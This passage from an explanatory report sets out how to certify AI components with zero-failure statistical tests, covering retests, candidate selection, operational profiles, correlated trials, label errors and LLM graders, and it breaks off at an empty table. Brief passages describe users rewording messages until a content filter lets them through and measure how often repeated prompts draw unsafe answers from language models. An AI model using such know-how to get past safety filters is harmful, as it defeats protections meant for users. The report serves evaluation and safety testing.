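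In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor also uses earlier results to choose which cases to try next, and the audits sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. This is consistent with the figure of 299, because an auditor who looks for weaknesses may need only a few cases to show that a component falls far short somewhere. Twenty trials without a failure, drawn from the operational profile, would give just 18% confidence in 99% reliability.

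### Trying again after a failure

The supplier of a rejected detector may ask for another test with 299 fresh entries, saying that the failure was bad luck. That may well be true, but repeated attempts raise the risk of false acceptance. If the detector is exactly 99% reliable, the risk rises from 5% with one attempt to 22% with five, 40% with ten, and 95% with 59.

Repeating the test until it passes also takes less time than it might seem, because most attempts end early. If a supplier starts again after every failure, a borderline detector with 99% reliability needs about 1,900 entries on average to reach 299 successes in a row, or 32 hours at one entry a minute. A detector with 98% reliability needs about 21,000 entries on average. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless the factory knows how many attempts came before it.

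If the factory wants to allow up to five attempts, it can divide the 5% risk of a false pass equally among them and require 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 entries with no failures per attempt. It has to announce this plan before the first attempt.

In the nuclear case, the developers would have repaired the software after a failure, and the question was how long the next test should be. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as a new product and repeat the original test of 4,603 demands. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient because, although it gives no credit for the successful demands before the failure, it also ignores the failure. A system that fails early in its test is probably a poor one, and repairing a single fault may not make it much better.

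They propose that the number of further demands should depend on when the failure happened. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must complete another 5,635 without a failure, for a total of 6,635. If it fails on demand 2,033, the second test is as long as the first, and after a later failure it is shorter. For the camera, the total is 473 entries, so a failure on entry 50 requires 423 more, and a failure on entry 299, the last of the first test, requires 174 more.

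Littlewood and Wright are uneasy about a failed test leading to a shorter second one. They prefer to state the requirement as a probability that the system will complete a certain number of future demands without failing. The second test is then always longer than the first, however late the failure occurs. Their preference seems right for a reactor, whose operator cares about running for the next year without a failure.

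Their rules assume that every failure probability is equally likely before testing, and they hold for an assessor who shares that assumption. The rule based on the total number of demands has the same weakness in limiting false acceptance as Single Risk Sequential Testing, because it gives a borderline system a second chance. With two tests, the risk of false acceptance rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

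### Why the old cases prove little after a repair

Suppose the factory recorded all the entries, and the detector missed a man in dark overalls crouching behind a pallet. The developers add his picture to the training data, retrain the detector and run the 299 recordings again. This time it passes every one. The result provides very little evidence of the detector's reliability, because the developers changed it until it passed these recordings, which are therefore no longer a random sample chosen independently of the detector.

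A detector that misses 2% of all entries would miss about six of the 299. If retraining corrects those six and nothing else, the detector gets a perfect score on the recordings but still misses about 2% of the people who walk in next week. The retraining may also have improved its detection of crouching people in general, in which case it is a better detector. Telling which happened requires a test on fresh entries, because the detector would get a perfect score on the old recordings either way.

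The size of the improvement is unknown even when a repair works. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault, since it may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate. A repair can also make the system worse by introducing a new fault. They admit that their rules don't account for this, because nobody can put an upper limit on how much damage a new fault might do. Retraining carries the same danger, and it changes many parameters at once.

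The old cases are still worth keeping as *regression tests*, which check that a new version can still do what the previous one could. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out such rules for AI agents in companies. Developers may not drop a failing case to get a new version through, and may retire an outdated one only after a formal review. Because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next, each case runs several times and passes only if every run succeeds. For safety rules, all cases must pass. This is a sensible condition for a release, but a 100% pass rate on a set of known cases does not carry a confidence level. Running each case ten times does not change this, because ten runs on the same crouching man cannot replace a sample of ten people drawn from the operational profile.

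Developers who repair each problem as it appears may worry more about problems they have not yet seen. Li and colleagues estimate the probability that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. Their method lets a developer check this estimate after every run and stop when it is low enough. However, the estimate leaves out repeated failures, which the factory also needs to count. If the detector regularly misses people in dark overalls, only the first miss counts as new, so the probability of a new kind of failure can fall below 1% while the detector still misses far more than 1% of entries. The method is useful when the developer can guard against every kind of failure already seen.

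### Choosing the best of many candidates

Developers usually have more than one candidate, such as several trained detectors or many prompts for the same language model. If they use the certification cases to pick the best one and then report its zero-failure result at 95% confidence, the claim is false. With 20 candidates, each exactly 99% reliable and failing independently, the chance that at least one passes all 299 cases is 64%. In practice, similar models fail on similar cases, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

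The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate on one set of cases and certify it on another. Developers can try as many candidates as they like on the first set, then test only the chosen one on 299 cases they did not use to choose it. The usual calculation then applies. If that candidate fails and they submit the runner-up, the earlier arithmetic on repeated attempts applies.

Alternatively, they can test all 20 on the certification cases at a stricter confidence level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% risk by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each candidate and raises the number of clean trials from 299 to 597. It works however much the candidates' failures overlap. The number of trials only doubles because it grows logarithmically as the allowed risk shrinks. However, all 20 candidates must take the longer test, which is easy with recorded images but tedious if someone has to walk past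 a camera for each trial.

Setting a classifier's threshold after seeing the test results also means choosing among candidates, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that this can make the classifier look better than it is.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, test both remedies on language models that screen messages or answers and block dangerous ones. The developer specifies what to block in the model's *system prompt*, a standing instruction. A good prompt misses few attacks and blocks few harmless messages. Their simpler method generates 20 prompts from training data, then tests them all on separate certification cases with the Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts whose missed-attack rate is demonstrably below the limit, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

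The correction makes it noticeably harder to qualify when there are few test cases. One of their data sets has 149 attacks for certification. At their 90% confidence level and a limit of 10% missed attacks, a single prompt chosen beforehand could miss nine and still qualify. With 20 candidates, each may miss only five. For one kind of attack, none of the 20 prompts qualified in 4 of the 12 combinations of model, data set and limit that they tried.

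Their other method keeps rewriting prompts in response to earlier certification results, which would normally spoil the certification cases. To prevent this, a program controls what the search receives from those cases. It first estimates an upper bound for each new prompt from the training cases, then uses the certification cases only to check that estimate. If the estimate is conservative enough, the program reports only that to the search. Otherwise, it gives the search a rounded figure and deducts the disclosure from a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out. Statisticians call this a *reusable holdout*. The method found a qualifying prompt in all 12 combinations.

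Jawad and colleagues also repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of one data set, with a limit of 20% missed attacks. It certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on fresh test cases. This is encouraging, but their limits range from 10% to 30%, and a factory that allows only 1% has much less room for this procedure. For most buyers, 299 fresh cases for one chosen candidate will be easier to obtain and far easier to explain.

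### When the component changes

The certificate covers only the version of the software that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test evidence for a reliability claim to come from that same version. Developers of self-driving cars can plot the decline in failures across versions and extrapolate the trend, but reliability does not always improve, so the templates call for some road testing of each new version. Tal and colleagues are stricter and restart the test count from zero after every correction, because the corrected software "is a different product".

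Even a minor update to a learned component can change its output on any input. Retraining the detector with a few hundred new pictures changes parameters it uses for every entry, including those it used to handle correctly. If the factory installs a new version every month and wants 99% reliability at 95% confidence for each, it needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean entries a year. The confidence applies to each version separately, so if all twelve fell just short of 99%, the chance that at least one would pass its test would be 46%.

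When a developer rents a language model from another company, that company can replace the model while the developer's prompt stays the same. Jawad and colleagues note that a change of model can invalidate the certificate for a prompt. The buyer of a component built on a rented model should therefore insist on a fixed version, or at least on notice before the model changes, and set aside enough fresh cases for the next test.

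## Whether the test cases stand for real use

A supplier could finish the camera test in one afternoon by having an employee in a yellow vest walk into the work area 299 times in good light. If the machine stops every time, the supplier has shown 99% reliability at 95% confidence, but only for entries like those, because the R in Rⁿ is the chance of passing a trial drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. If the engineer left out the night shift or people in dark overalls, the factory can't infer from the result how reliably the machine would stop in those cases.

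*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the test cases with the same probabilities they would have in actual use. Strigini and Littlewood regard this as the only kind of testing that directly supports an estimate of reliability.

### One classifier with three scores

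Wiesbrock uses a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much accuracy depends on the mix of cases. The supplier has promised a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two testers. One picks 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94%, while the other picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so 1,000 randomly chosen pictures would show about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and the classifier would get 90.7% of them right. The supplier has kept its promise, but neither tester has measured the accuracy the customer will get.

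Both testers could have reached 90.7% by weighting their cat results by 4/7 and their dog results by 3/7. Wiesbrock recommends weighting for test sets that already exist. The tester assigns each case to a class, compares the class's share of the test with its share of real use, and weights the results accordingly. He warns that the tester must also recalculate the statistical significance.

Reweighting a clean test result to match real use leaves the score at 100%, because an average of zero failures is zero under any weights, but the upper bound on the failure rate can still rise. Suppose that 269 of the camera's 299 clean entries took place by day and 30 by night, but that half of all real entries happen at night. Thirty clean entries are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at night. A detector that fails this often at night and never by day would fail on 4.75% of entries in real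 use, so the upper bound is 4.75%.

A simple rule gives almost the same answer. If no condition is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate under the test mix. Here c is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the bound rises from 1% to 5%. The rule requires the test cases within each condition to be typical of that condition in use. It gives no useful bound if the test left out a condition that occurs in use, since c is then infinite.

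### Building the operational profile

The most direct way to get representative cases is to take them from real use. The factory could film the work area for some weeks, with another safeguard protecting the workers, and draw 299 entries at random from the recordings. This captures combinations that nobody would have thought of, but it misses whatever did not happen in those weeks, such as workers entering in winter coats if the filming took place in June.

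Wiesbrock models the profile instead. He starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of everything that can occur where the component has to work, including each thing's properties and relations to other things. For a train's obstacle detector, the list includes the weather, the track, signals, crossing roads and vehicles. The modeller divides each property into a few classes, such as snow, heavy rain, rain and no rain. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case, and each abstract case receives a probability. If "dog" has probability 3/7 and a third of dogs are black, "black dog" gets 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7. Wiesbrock calls the ontology with its probabilities a *probabilistically extended ontology*.

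A railway model has far too many combinations of properties for anyone to enter their probabilities by hand. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller therefore enters only how often each property occurs on its own, which a weather service or railway institute can often supply. The modeller also describes roughly how the properties depend on one another, for example that snow does not fall in warm weather or that faster lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then finds the joint distribution that follows these descriptions as closely as possible while keeping the separate frequencies unchanged. The modeller can add noise to loosen a dependency that is only a tendency.

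These dependencies can decide whether a detector meets its requirement. Suppose 10% of the factory's entries happen at night and 20% of the people who enter wear dark overalls. If clothing is unrelated to the time of day, 2% of entries are at night and in dark overalls. If the whole night shift wears dark overalls, 10% are. A detector that misses a fifth of the night entries in dark overalls and no others is 99.6% reliable in the first case and 98% reliable in the second.

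Once the model is complete, a program draws abstract cases according to their probabilities and fills in concrete values. If "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, the program might pick 87 km/h. Conventional testers often use *combinatorial testing* instead, which covers many combinations of properties with few cases. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it selects about as many yellowish dogs as black ones, regardless of how common each is. In Wiesbrock's earlier experiments with a simple example, even a rough statistical model did significantly better than combinatorial testing.

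The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the properties into classes. Wiesbrock would keep dividing until the component is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. He admits that this is hardly achievable with realistic resources, and he has yet to compare the method with conventional ones on a full AI test. The 95% confidence does not account for errors in the model, and Strigini and Littlewood list confidence in the operational profile among the practical limits of statistical testing. Writing the profile down is still worthwhile because it lets the customer and supplier dispute its frequencies before the test. Wiesbrock suggests making it part of the requirements.

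### What 299 cases show about subgroups

A random sample contains few cases of any rare condition, as with the night entries. If 5% of the people who enter the work area are crouching, the 299 entries will include about 15 of them, and after 15 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for crouching people is about 18%.

Wiesbrock gives an example of an average that hides discrimination. A railway requires its detector to miss at most one person in 100 million. The detector misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement while missing dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. He concludes that the limit has to hold for each group separately. To test one group, the tester fixes the property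 that defines it in the model and draws everything else from that group's distribution.

Suppose the factory requires 99% reliability in each of ten conditions, such as ten combinations of lighting and clothing. It then needs 299 trials without a failure in each condition, or 2,990 in total. If it accepts a detector only when all ten tests are passed, a detector that falls short in any condition has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because it would have to pass the test for that condition.

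The risk is higher if the factory intends to use the detector in whichever conditions it passes. If the detector falls just short of 99% in all ten, the risk that it passes at least one test is about 40%, the same as with ten attempts at a single test. To have 95% confidence in all the claims together, the factory can again divide the 5% risk by ten. Each condition then needs 528 clean trials, or 5,280 in total.

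Tests this long also reject many good detectors. One that is 99.9% reliable in every condition passes 2,990 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. The factory will usually do better to select the few conditions where failure is most likely or most harmful, or to allow some failures in a longer test. However, certifying the conditions separately means the factory no longer needs to know how common each one is, because if the failure rate is at most 1% in every condition, it is at most 1% in any mixture of them.

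### Images from the same scene

An engineer who tests with recorded images can easily overestimate the number of independent trials. Suppose 300 images come from 30 scenes, with ten almost identical frames from each. If the detector always gets all the frames of a scene right or all of them wrong, the set amounts to 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures is then 9.5% instead of 1%. A detector that is exactly 99% reliable passes this test 74% of the time, compared with 5% for 300 independent images.

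Real frames from the same scene usually agree less than perfectly. If each scene has a 50% chance of being one whose frames all pass or all fail together, and frames in the other scenes fail independently, the bound is about 1.9%. The engineer rarely knows how strongly frames agree, so it is safer to count scenes. The 9.5% bound holds however the frames within a scene are related, as long as the scenes are independent. To demonstrate 99% reliability, the engineer needs 299 scenes, and one randomly chosen frame from each is enough.

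Live entries can be related in the same way. If ten employees each walk into the work area 30 times, some may be consistently easy for the detector to recognise and others consistently difficult. In the worst case, the 300 entries amount to only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

### Doubts about independence

Dependence can also arise because one trial affects the next. A failure may corrupt a program's state and make further failures more likely, or a self-driving car may enter conditions that cause several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao study how much an assessor can conclude from a test with no failures when trials may be dependent in this way.

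In the model, every run has the same overall failure probability x, but a run that follows a failure fails with probability λ. If λ equals x, the runs are independent, and if λ is larger, failures tend to cluster. The model assumes that each run depends only on the previous one and that x and λ stay constant. The assessor knows neither number but states a few beliefs beforehand, such as being 75% sure that the software meets its developers' target. Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

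Surprisingly, further clean runs can reduce the assessor's confidence. The most pessimistic explanation for a clean record is that λ equals 1, meaning the software would fail every time after its first failure. Such software either fails from the first run or passes the whole test, so 1,000 clean runs are as likely as one. For good software whose failures are independent, a longer clean record is less likely, because even a small failure probability eventually produces a failure. A long enough clean record therefore favours the pessimistic explanation.

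In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the software passes 100,000 runs, and the developers' target is at most one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.0047%. If the assessor starts with a 0.35% belief that the runs are positively correlated, the bound is 10%. Salako and Zhao call this a difference of four orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 2,100. The bound rises this much because 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt, and the failure-free runs have raised the assessor's belief in correlation above 1%.

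The effect also appears in a test as short as the camera's. Suppose the assessor is 75% sure before the test that the detector is at least 99.9% reliable. If the assessor is also certain that the entries are independent, 299 clean ones raise the lowest justified confidence in 99% reliability to about 98%. If the assessor instead sees a 5% chance that the entries are positively correlated, that confidence is only 90% after 299 clean entries, and it falls to 43% after 3,000.

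A few isolated failures would help this assessor, because they would rule out the possibility that one failure leads to endless failures. Confidence could then approach certainty, though only after much more testing. Confidence also stops falling if the software might have no faults, but it levels off. If the assessor starts with a 70% belief in perfection and a 5% belief in positive correlation, confidence can never exceed about 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or 93%. The possibility of perfection is of little use for a learned detector, which will always make some errors.

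The worst case in this model is extreme for a camera, which can miss one person and still detect the next. Salako and Zhao also cite an earlier analysis by Chen and Mills in which a modest positive correlation made little difference to the bounds. But they note that a long run without failures may have a more ordinary explanation, such as that all the cases were easy or that the procedure that generates them never produces difficult ones. More cases from the same source would not reveal either problem, so the engineer has to check how the cases were chosen.

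Engineers can often prevent one trial from affecting the next. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing control programs that a vendor has trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. It runs the program as a black box in a simulator. One trial is a complete episode, which fails if the program misses the customer's goal or exceeds the permitted amount of unsafe behaviour. Before each episode, *CORE-RL* resets the simulator to a fresh random state and draws the starting state and all sensor and action noise independently of earlier episodes, so nothing carries over. It then calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound from the number of failed episodes.

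The factory can draw the person, clothing, route and time of day at random for each entry. A chatbot's tester can start every trial in a new conversation with an empty memory. This removes carry-over between trials, but the tester still has to draw the trials from a distribution that matches real use.

### New prompts and repeated prompts

If a language model passes 299 runs of one prompt, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on that prompt at most 1% of the time, but learns nothing about the other prompts users will send.

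Suppose a model always fails on 5% of users' prompts and never fails on the rest. If a tester draws one prompt at random and runs it 299 times, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures. That chance falls to about 1 in 4.6 million if the tester draws 299 prompts at random and runs each one once. If the model instead fails 5% of the time on every prompt, both tests have the same chance of showing no failures. So for the same number of runs, new prompts are never worse than repeated ones as evidence of overall reliability.

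*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) explains why it is useful to test the same prompt repeatedly. Users and automated agents may resend a prompt after a refusal, so a failure that is rare on each attempt can become likely over many. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

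*Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* is named after engineering tests that expose electronics to heat or vibration to make them fail sooner. The stress comes mainly from *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Broadwater tested four models on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, much as in an ordinary benchmark. It then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A judge labelled every answer, and an answer counted as a failure if it was unsafe or incoherent.

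At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5% of its 9,000 answers and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8%. For all four models, the share of prompts without a single failure was lower in the repeated runs than in the three-run test. This is expected because three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. A hundred clean runs lower this bound to 3%.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter paper on the same method, reports that 81.7% of prompt-model combinations had no failure in three runs. It concludes that testing with few runs systematically underestimates the failure rate, but random variation alone would not cause that bias, because the expected share of failed answers is the same for one run per prompt as for a hundred. Repetition instead increases the number of prompts that have failed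 at least once. In the longer paper's calibration runs, the average failure rate was already above zero with one run per prompt.

The two papers also differ on the number of prompts and the effect of temperature. The shorter one reports about 225 prompts and more frequent failures as temperature rises. In the longer one's main comparison, temperature made little difference for three of the models, and the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3% as temperature rose. The calibration runs, which both papers report, used a single model, whose failure rate rose slightly from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. These results leave open whether a higher temperature makes a model less safe.

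Neither design can replace a sample of real use. The 9,000 answers from each model come from only 90 prompts. If every answer had passed, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate across prompts of this kind would have been 3.3%, compared with 0.03% for 9,000 independent cases. Broadwater treats the uncertainty estimates with caution because repeated answers share the same model and servers, which makes their independence an approximation.

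Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by an expected number of queries to estimate 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This would be right for a service whose users send the same mix of risky requests as the test set. But the test set contains five prompts from each category, however common such requests are, and most services receive mainly harmless ones.

### Simulated cases

Staging hundreds of varied entries is slow, and some would be too dangerous to stage. Wiesbrock recommends simulation because representative, labelled test data are expensive to collect. The research project AI-LOK tried this with a rudimentary model of the railway environment. It drew abstract cases from the model, added concrete details and rendered them in simulators to test an object detector.

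Zero failures in 299 simulated entries supports 99% reliability on simulated entries. Some entries may pass in the simulator but fail in reality, for instance because rendered people stand out too clearly from the background. If g is the share of such entries, the real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus g. More simulations can tighten the bound on the simulated rate but don't change g.

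To show that g is at most 1% at 95% confidence, the engineer could stage 299 real entries, recreate each one, and check that none passes in the simulator but fails in reality. However, if the detector passes all 299 real entries, the engineer has met the requirement without the simulator. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real trials only if there is already good evidence that the simulator is realistic, perhaps from comparisons with earlier detectors. It is still useful for finding failures in rare or dangerous situations, such as a child climbing into the machine.

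### When use changes after the test

The operational profile can change even if the detector does not. If night entries rise from 10% to 30% of the total, no condition is more than three times as common as in the test, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to at most 3%. This calculation does not work for kinds of entry that were absent from the test. If the factory introduces grey vests and 5% of the people who enter wear them, the detector might miss all of these people, so the bound becomes 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

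The factory can notice many such changes without knowing whether the detector has failed. It can measure what share of entries happen at night or involve each type of clothing, and compare these shares with those in the test. If one condition has become much more common, the factory can test the detector separately under that condition. It can also test the detector with anything new before introducing it.

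GS and colleagues test for some changes in advance by adding noise of different strengths to what the control program senses and to the actions it takes, then calculating a separate bound for each combination. The bounds show in which of these conditions the program meets its requirement. Testing the camera at every combination of five levels of lens dirt and five levels of lighting would require 25 × 299 = 7,475 trials without a failure. The results would cover only the kinds of change that the noise imitates. Testing on blurred pictures of yellow vests, for example, does not measure how well the detector recognises grey ones.

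A content filter is a harder case because its decisions affect what it receives. People whose messages it blocks may reword them until one gets through, and others may copy the successful wording. A random sample of last month's messages can then be a poor guide to next month's, even if it was representative when the tester drew it.

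## How a pass is judged

The calculations so far assume that the engineer scores every trial correctly. In most tests, a few scoring mistakes matter little. Ten wrong entries in the answer key of a 10,000-question benchmark can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a zero-failure test, one wrong entry can make a perfect component fail. The opposite mistake, scoring a failure as a pass, can let a bad component pass and is harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to re-examine a pass.

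### Wrong reference answers

If the factory tests the detector on recorded images, someone has to *label* each image beforehand as showing a person or not. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong. A perfect detector disagrees with every wrong label, and each disagreement counts as a failure, so it passes only if all 299 labels are right. The probability of that is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5%. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it passes 74% of the time. For a perfect detector to pass 95% of the time, at most one label in about 5,800 can be wrong.

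Public image collections are far from this standard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares existing labels with later human judgments and finds that 0.8% are wrong in CIFAR-10's test set and 11.1% in ImageNet's validation set. A perfect classifier would pass a test on 299 random CIFAR-10 images about 9% of the time, and would practically never pass one on ImageNet. Guo also ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet, and 61% of the images that all of them got wrong were mislabelled. Two human relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so relabelling doesn't settle every case.

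*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which re-annotates the ImageNet images from scratch, finds that test sets derived from ImageNet contain label errors at 1.7 to 5.8 times the original rate. Guo's results suggest one reason is that builders of difficult test sets often keep the images that classifiers get wrong, and a wrong label can make a correct answer look like a mistake. A factory that filled its test with images that earlier detectors got wrong would collect label errors in the same way.

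The 299 images are few enough to check one by one. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports that people working with a language model label more accurately than either crowd workers or the model alone. The factory should check the labels before it runs the detector, so that the results can't influence them.

### Failures that the grader misses

A *grader* is whatever decides between pass and fail, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and scores the rest as passes. A detector that fails 1% of the time then has a recorded failure rate of 0.8%, and the factory has to put that figure into the formula:

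n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008) = 372.97

The factory therefore needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. If it stops at 299, a borderline detector passes 9% of the time. The required number of trials is roughly inversely proportional to the catch rate, so a grader that catches half of all failures requires 598 trials.

Veterinary officials use the same calculation, which allows for infected animals that test negative, to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* assumes a blood test that detects 80% of infections. Showing at 95% confidence that fewer than 3.5% of cattle herds are infected then requires testing 106 herds, compared with 85 for a perfect test. The 80% is uncertain, because the test detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials. At 59%, the survey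 would need 144 herds.

Labelling errors can also hide failures. If an image with a person in it is labelled as empty, a detector that overlooks the person passes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four widely used collections and found that the original labels left out between 11% and 42% of the visible objects. The highest figure, for the driving collection KITTI, includes areas that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". Many of the missing objects are tiny. When only clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high are counted, the number missing is between 2.4% and 7.3% of the number originally labelled.

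The factory needs to know how many of the detector's misses the labellers also overlooked. Someone crouching in dark overalls is hard for both to see. Even if the labels omit only 1% of all people, they might omit half of those that a borderline detector misses. That detector would then pass 299 trials about 22% of the time.

### Language models as graders

Checking whether a machine stopped is simple, but a chatbot's answer has to be read, and developers increasingly leave this to another language model. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) measured how well language models judge AI agents that look up test results and order drugs in simulated hospital records. She made 416 faulty runs by copying correct ones and planting one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check.

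Six language models that were given the full record of a run caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct runs. When they were given only the final answer, they could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones and flagged 56% of the correct runs on average.

None of these models could grade a zero-failure test alone. The model that caught 96% of the errors would need only 311 clean trials, but its 14% false-alarm rate means that even a perfect component would almost never pass. The model with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 71% of the errors. It would need 421 clean trials, and a perfect component would pass about 1.5% of the time.

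The factory could allow some flags to account for false alarms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes such a method for disease surveys. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a survey of 500 people can have up to 14 positive tests and still show that fewer than 1% carry a tapeworm. But the surveyors have to know the test's false-alarm rate. If they overestimate it, they dismiss real infections as false alarms and may wrongly declare a region free of the disease.

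Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out this approach for language models. If a grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, a component with failure probability p has a flag rate of

f + (s − f) × p

One of Ghafouri's graders caught 89% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct outputs. It would flag 5.84% of outputs from a component that fails 1% of the time and 5% from a perfect one. Telling the two components apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes nearly 8,000 trials, even if both of the grader's error rates are known exactly.

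In practice, the grader's error rates have to be estimated from a smaller human-labelled set, and Feng and colleagues make the acceptance limit stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. One of their illustrations uses 100 human labels, 10,000 grader labels and a permitted failure rate of 25%. If the permitted rate were 1%, 100 human labels would not be enough. A 5% false-alarm rate measured on 100 good answers has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the 1-point difference in failure rate between a borderline component and a perfect one.

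Having a person review every flag takes less work. If the reviewer is reliable, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the failures the grader missed. With the same grader, the factory needs 336 clean trials, and the reviewer has to read about 17 false alarms.

The direction of the errors varies with the model and the task. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise human rights violations, three of four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Under one set of instructions, one of them missed about twenty violations for every false alarm. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of legal answers was too strict, rejecting 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepting 3% of those they considered wrong.

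A high rate of agreement with people can therefore be misleading. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a grader matched reported security flaws to known ones and agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 cases. In both disagreements, the grader wrongly rejected a match, and a check of every match it accepted in the study found one error. That accuracy is good enough for comparing methods, but if a grader wrongly failed 4% of good answers, a perfect component would pass all 299 trials only about once in 200,000 attempts.

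Graders tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Ghafouri's main score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged. The best single model scored 0.81, and combining all six models raised this to about 0.85. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 84 cases that a specialised grading model got wrong with high confidence. In 73 of them, the middle verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

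Adding a different kind of grader helps more. Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based program that checks, for example, whether the agent looked up a laboratory value before placing an order. The program caught 71% of the planted errors on its own and 97% when combined with a majority vote of the models. The benchmark's own grader had accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

### Testing the grader first

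The factory can run a zero-failure test on the grader by giving it 59 known failures. If it catches them all, the factory can claim at 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 95% of failures. A component that fails 1% of the time then has a recorded failure rate of at least 0.95%, so the main test needs 314 clean trials.

The grader's test and the component's test each carry a 5% risk of a wrong pass, but the risk of certifying a bad component is still at most 5%, because both must pass. If the grader catches less than 95% of failures, it passes its own test at most 5% of the time. If it catches 95% or more, a component that falls short passes the main test at most 5% of the time.

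The 59 failures have to resemble the ones the component would produce in use. In Ghafouri's study, a majority of the graders caught every wrong-patient error but only 35% of the misreported laboratory values. If all of a component's failures were misreported laboratory values, a test judged by those graders would need 855 clean trials.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the human labels used to calibrate a grader also contain errors. Suppose human reviewers find 80 of 100 failures, and the grader catches 76 of those 80 but none of the other 20. Its catch rate appears to be 95% when measured against the human labels, but the true rate is 76%. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but it assumes that people and the grader make mistakes independently, which they don't in this example. Planted failures avoid this problem because whoever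 planted them knows the right answer.

### Setting a threshold by the test

Many components produce a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. In their study of age checks at shop tills, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold just above the highest age estimate for any under-age face in the test set. They then rate the software by the share of adults it lets through without a check. They base the threshold on the under-age faces because selling alcohol to a child is a legal problem for the shop, while checking an adult's age only takes staff time.

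The study compared two age-estimation algorithms, CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN, on MORPH-II, a database of police photographs. The largest test set had 1,550 images of people aged 12 to 17. The smaller sets were a random 600 of those images, 200 of the 600, and 60 of the 200. Because the sets are nested, adding faces can raise an algorithm's threshold but never lower it, so each larger set is at least as hard as the smaller ones. In an earlier simulation with separately drawn sets, a single outlier had made the threshold higher for 600 faces than for 1,500.

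The table gives the share of adults aged 18 to 49 who passed without a check. Each algorithm had three versions, trained from different random starting points, and the range across them is in brackets.

| Under-age images, all flagged | CORAL-CNN | OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
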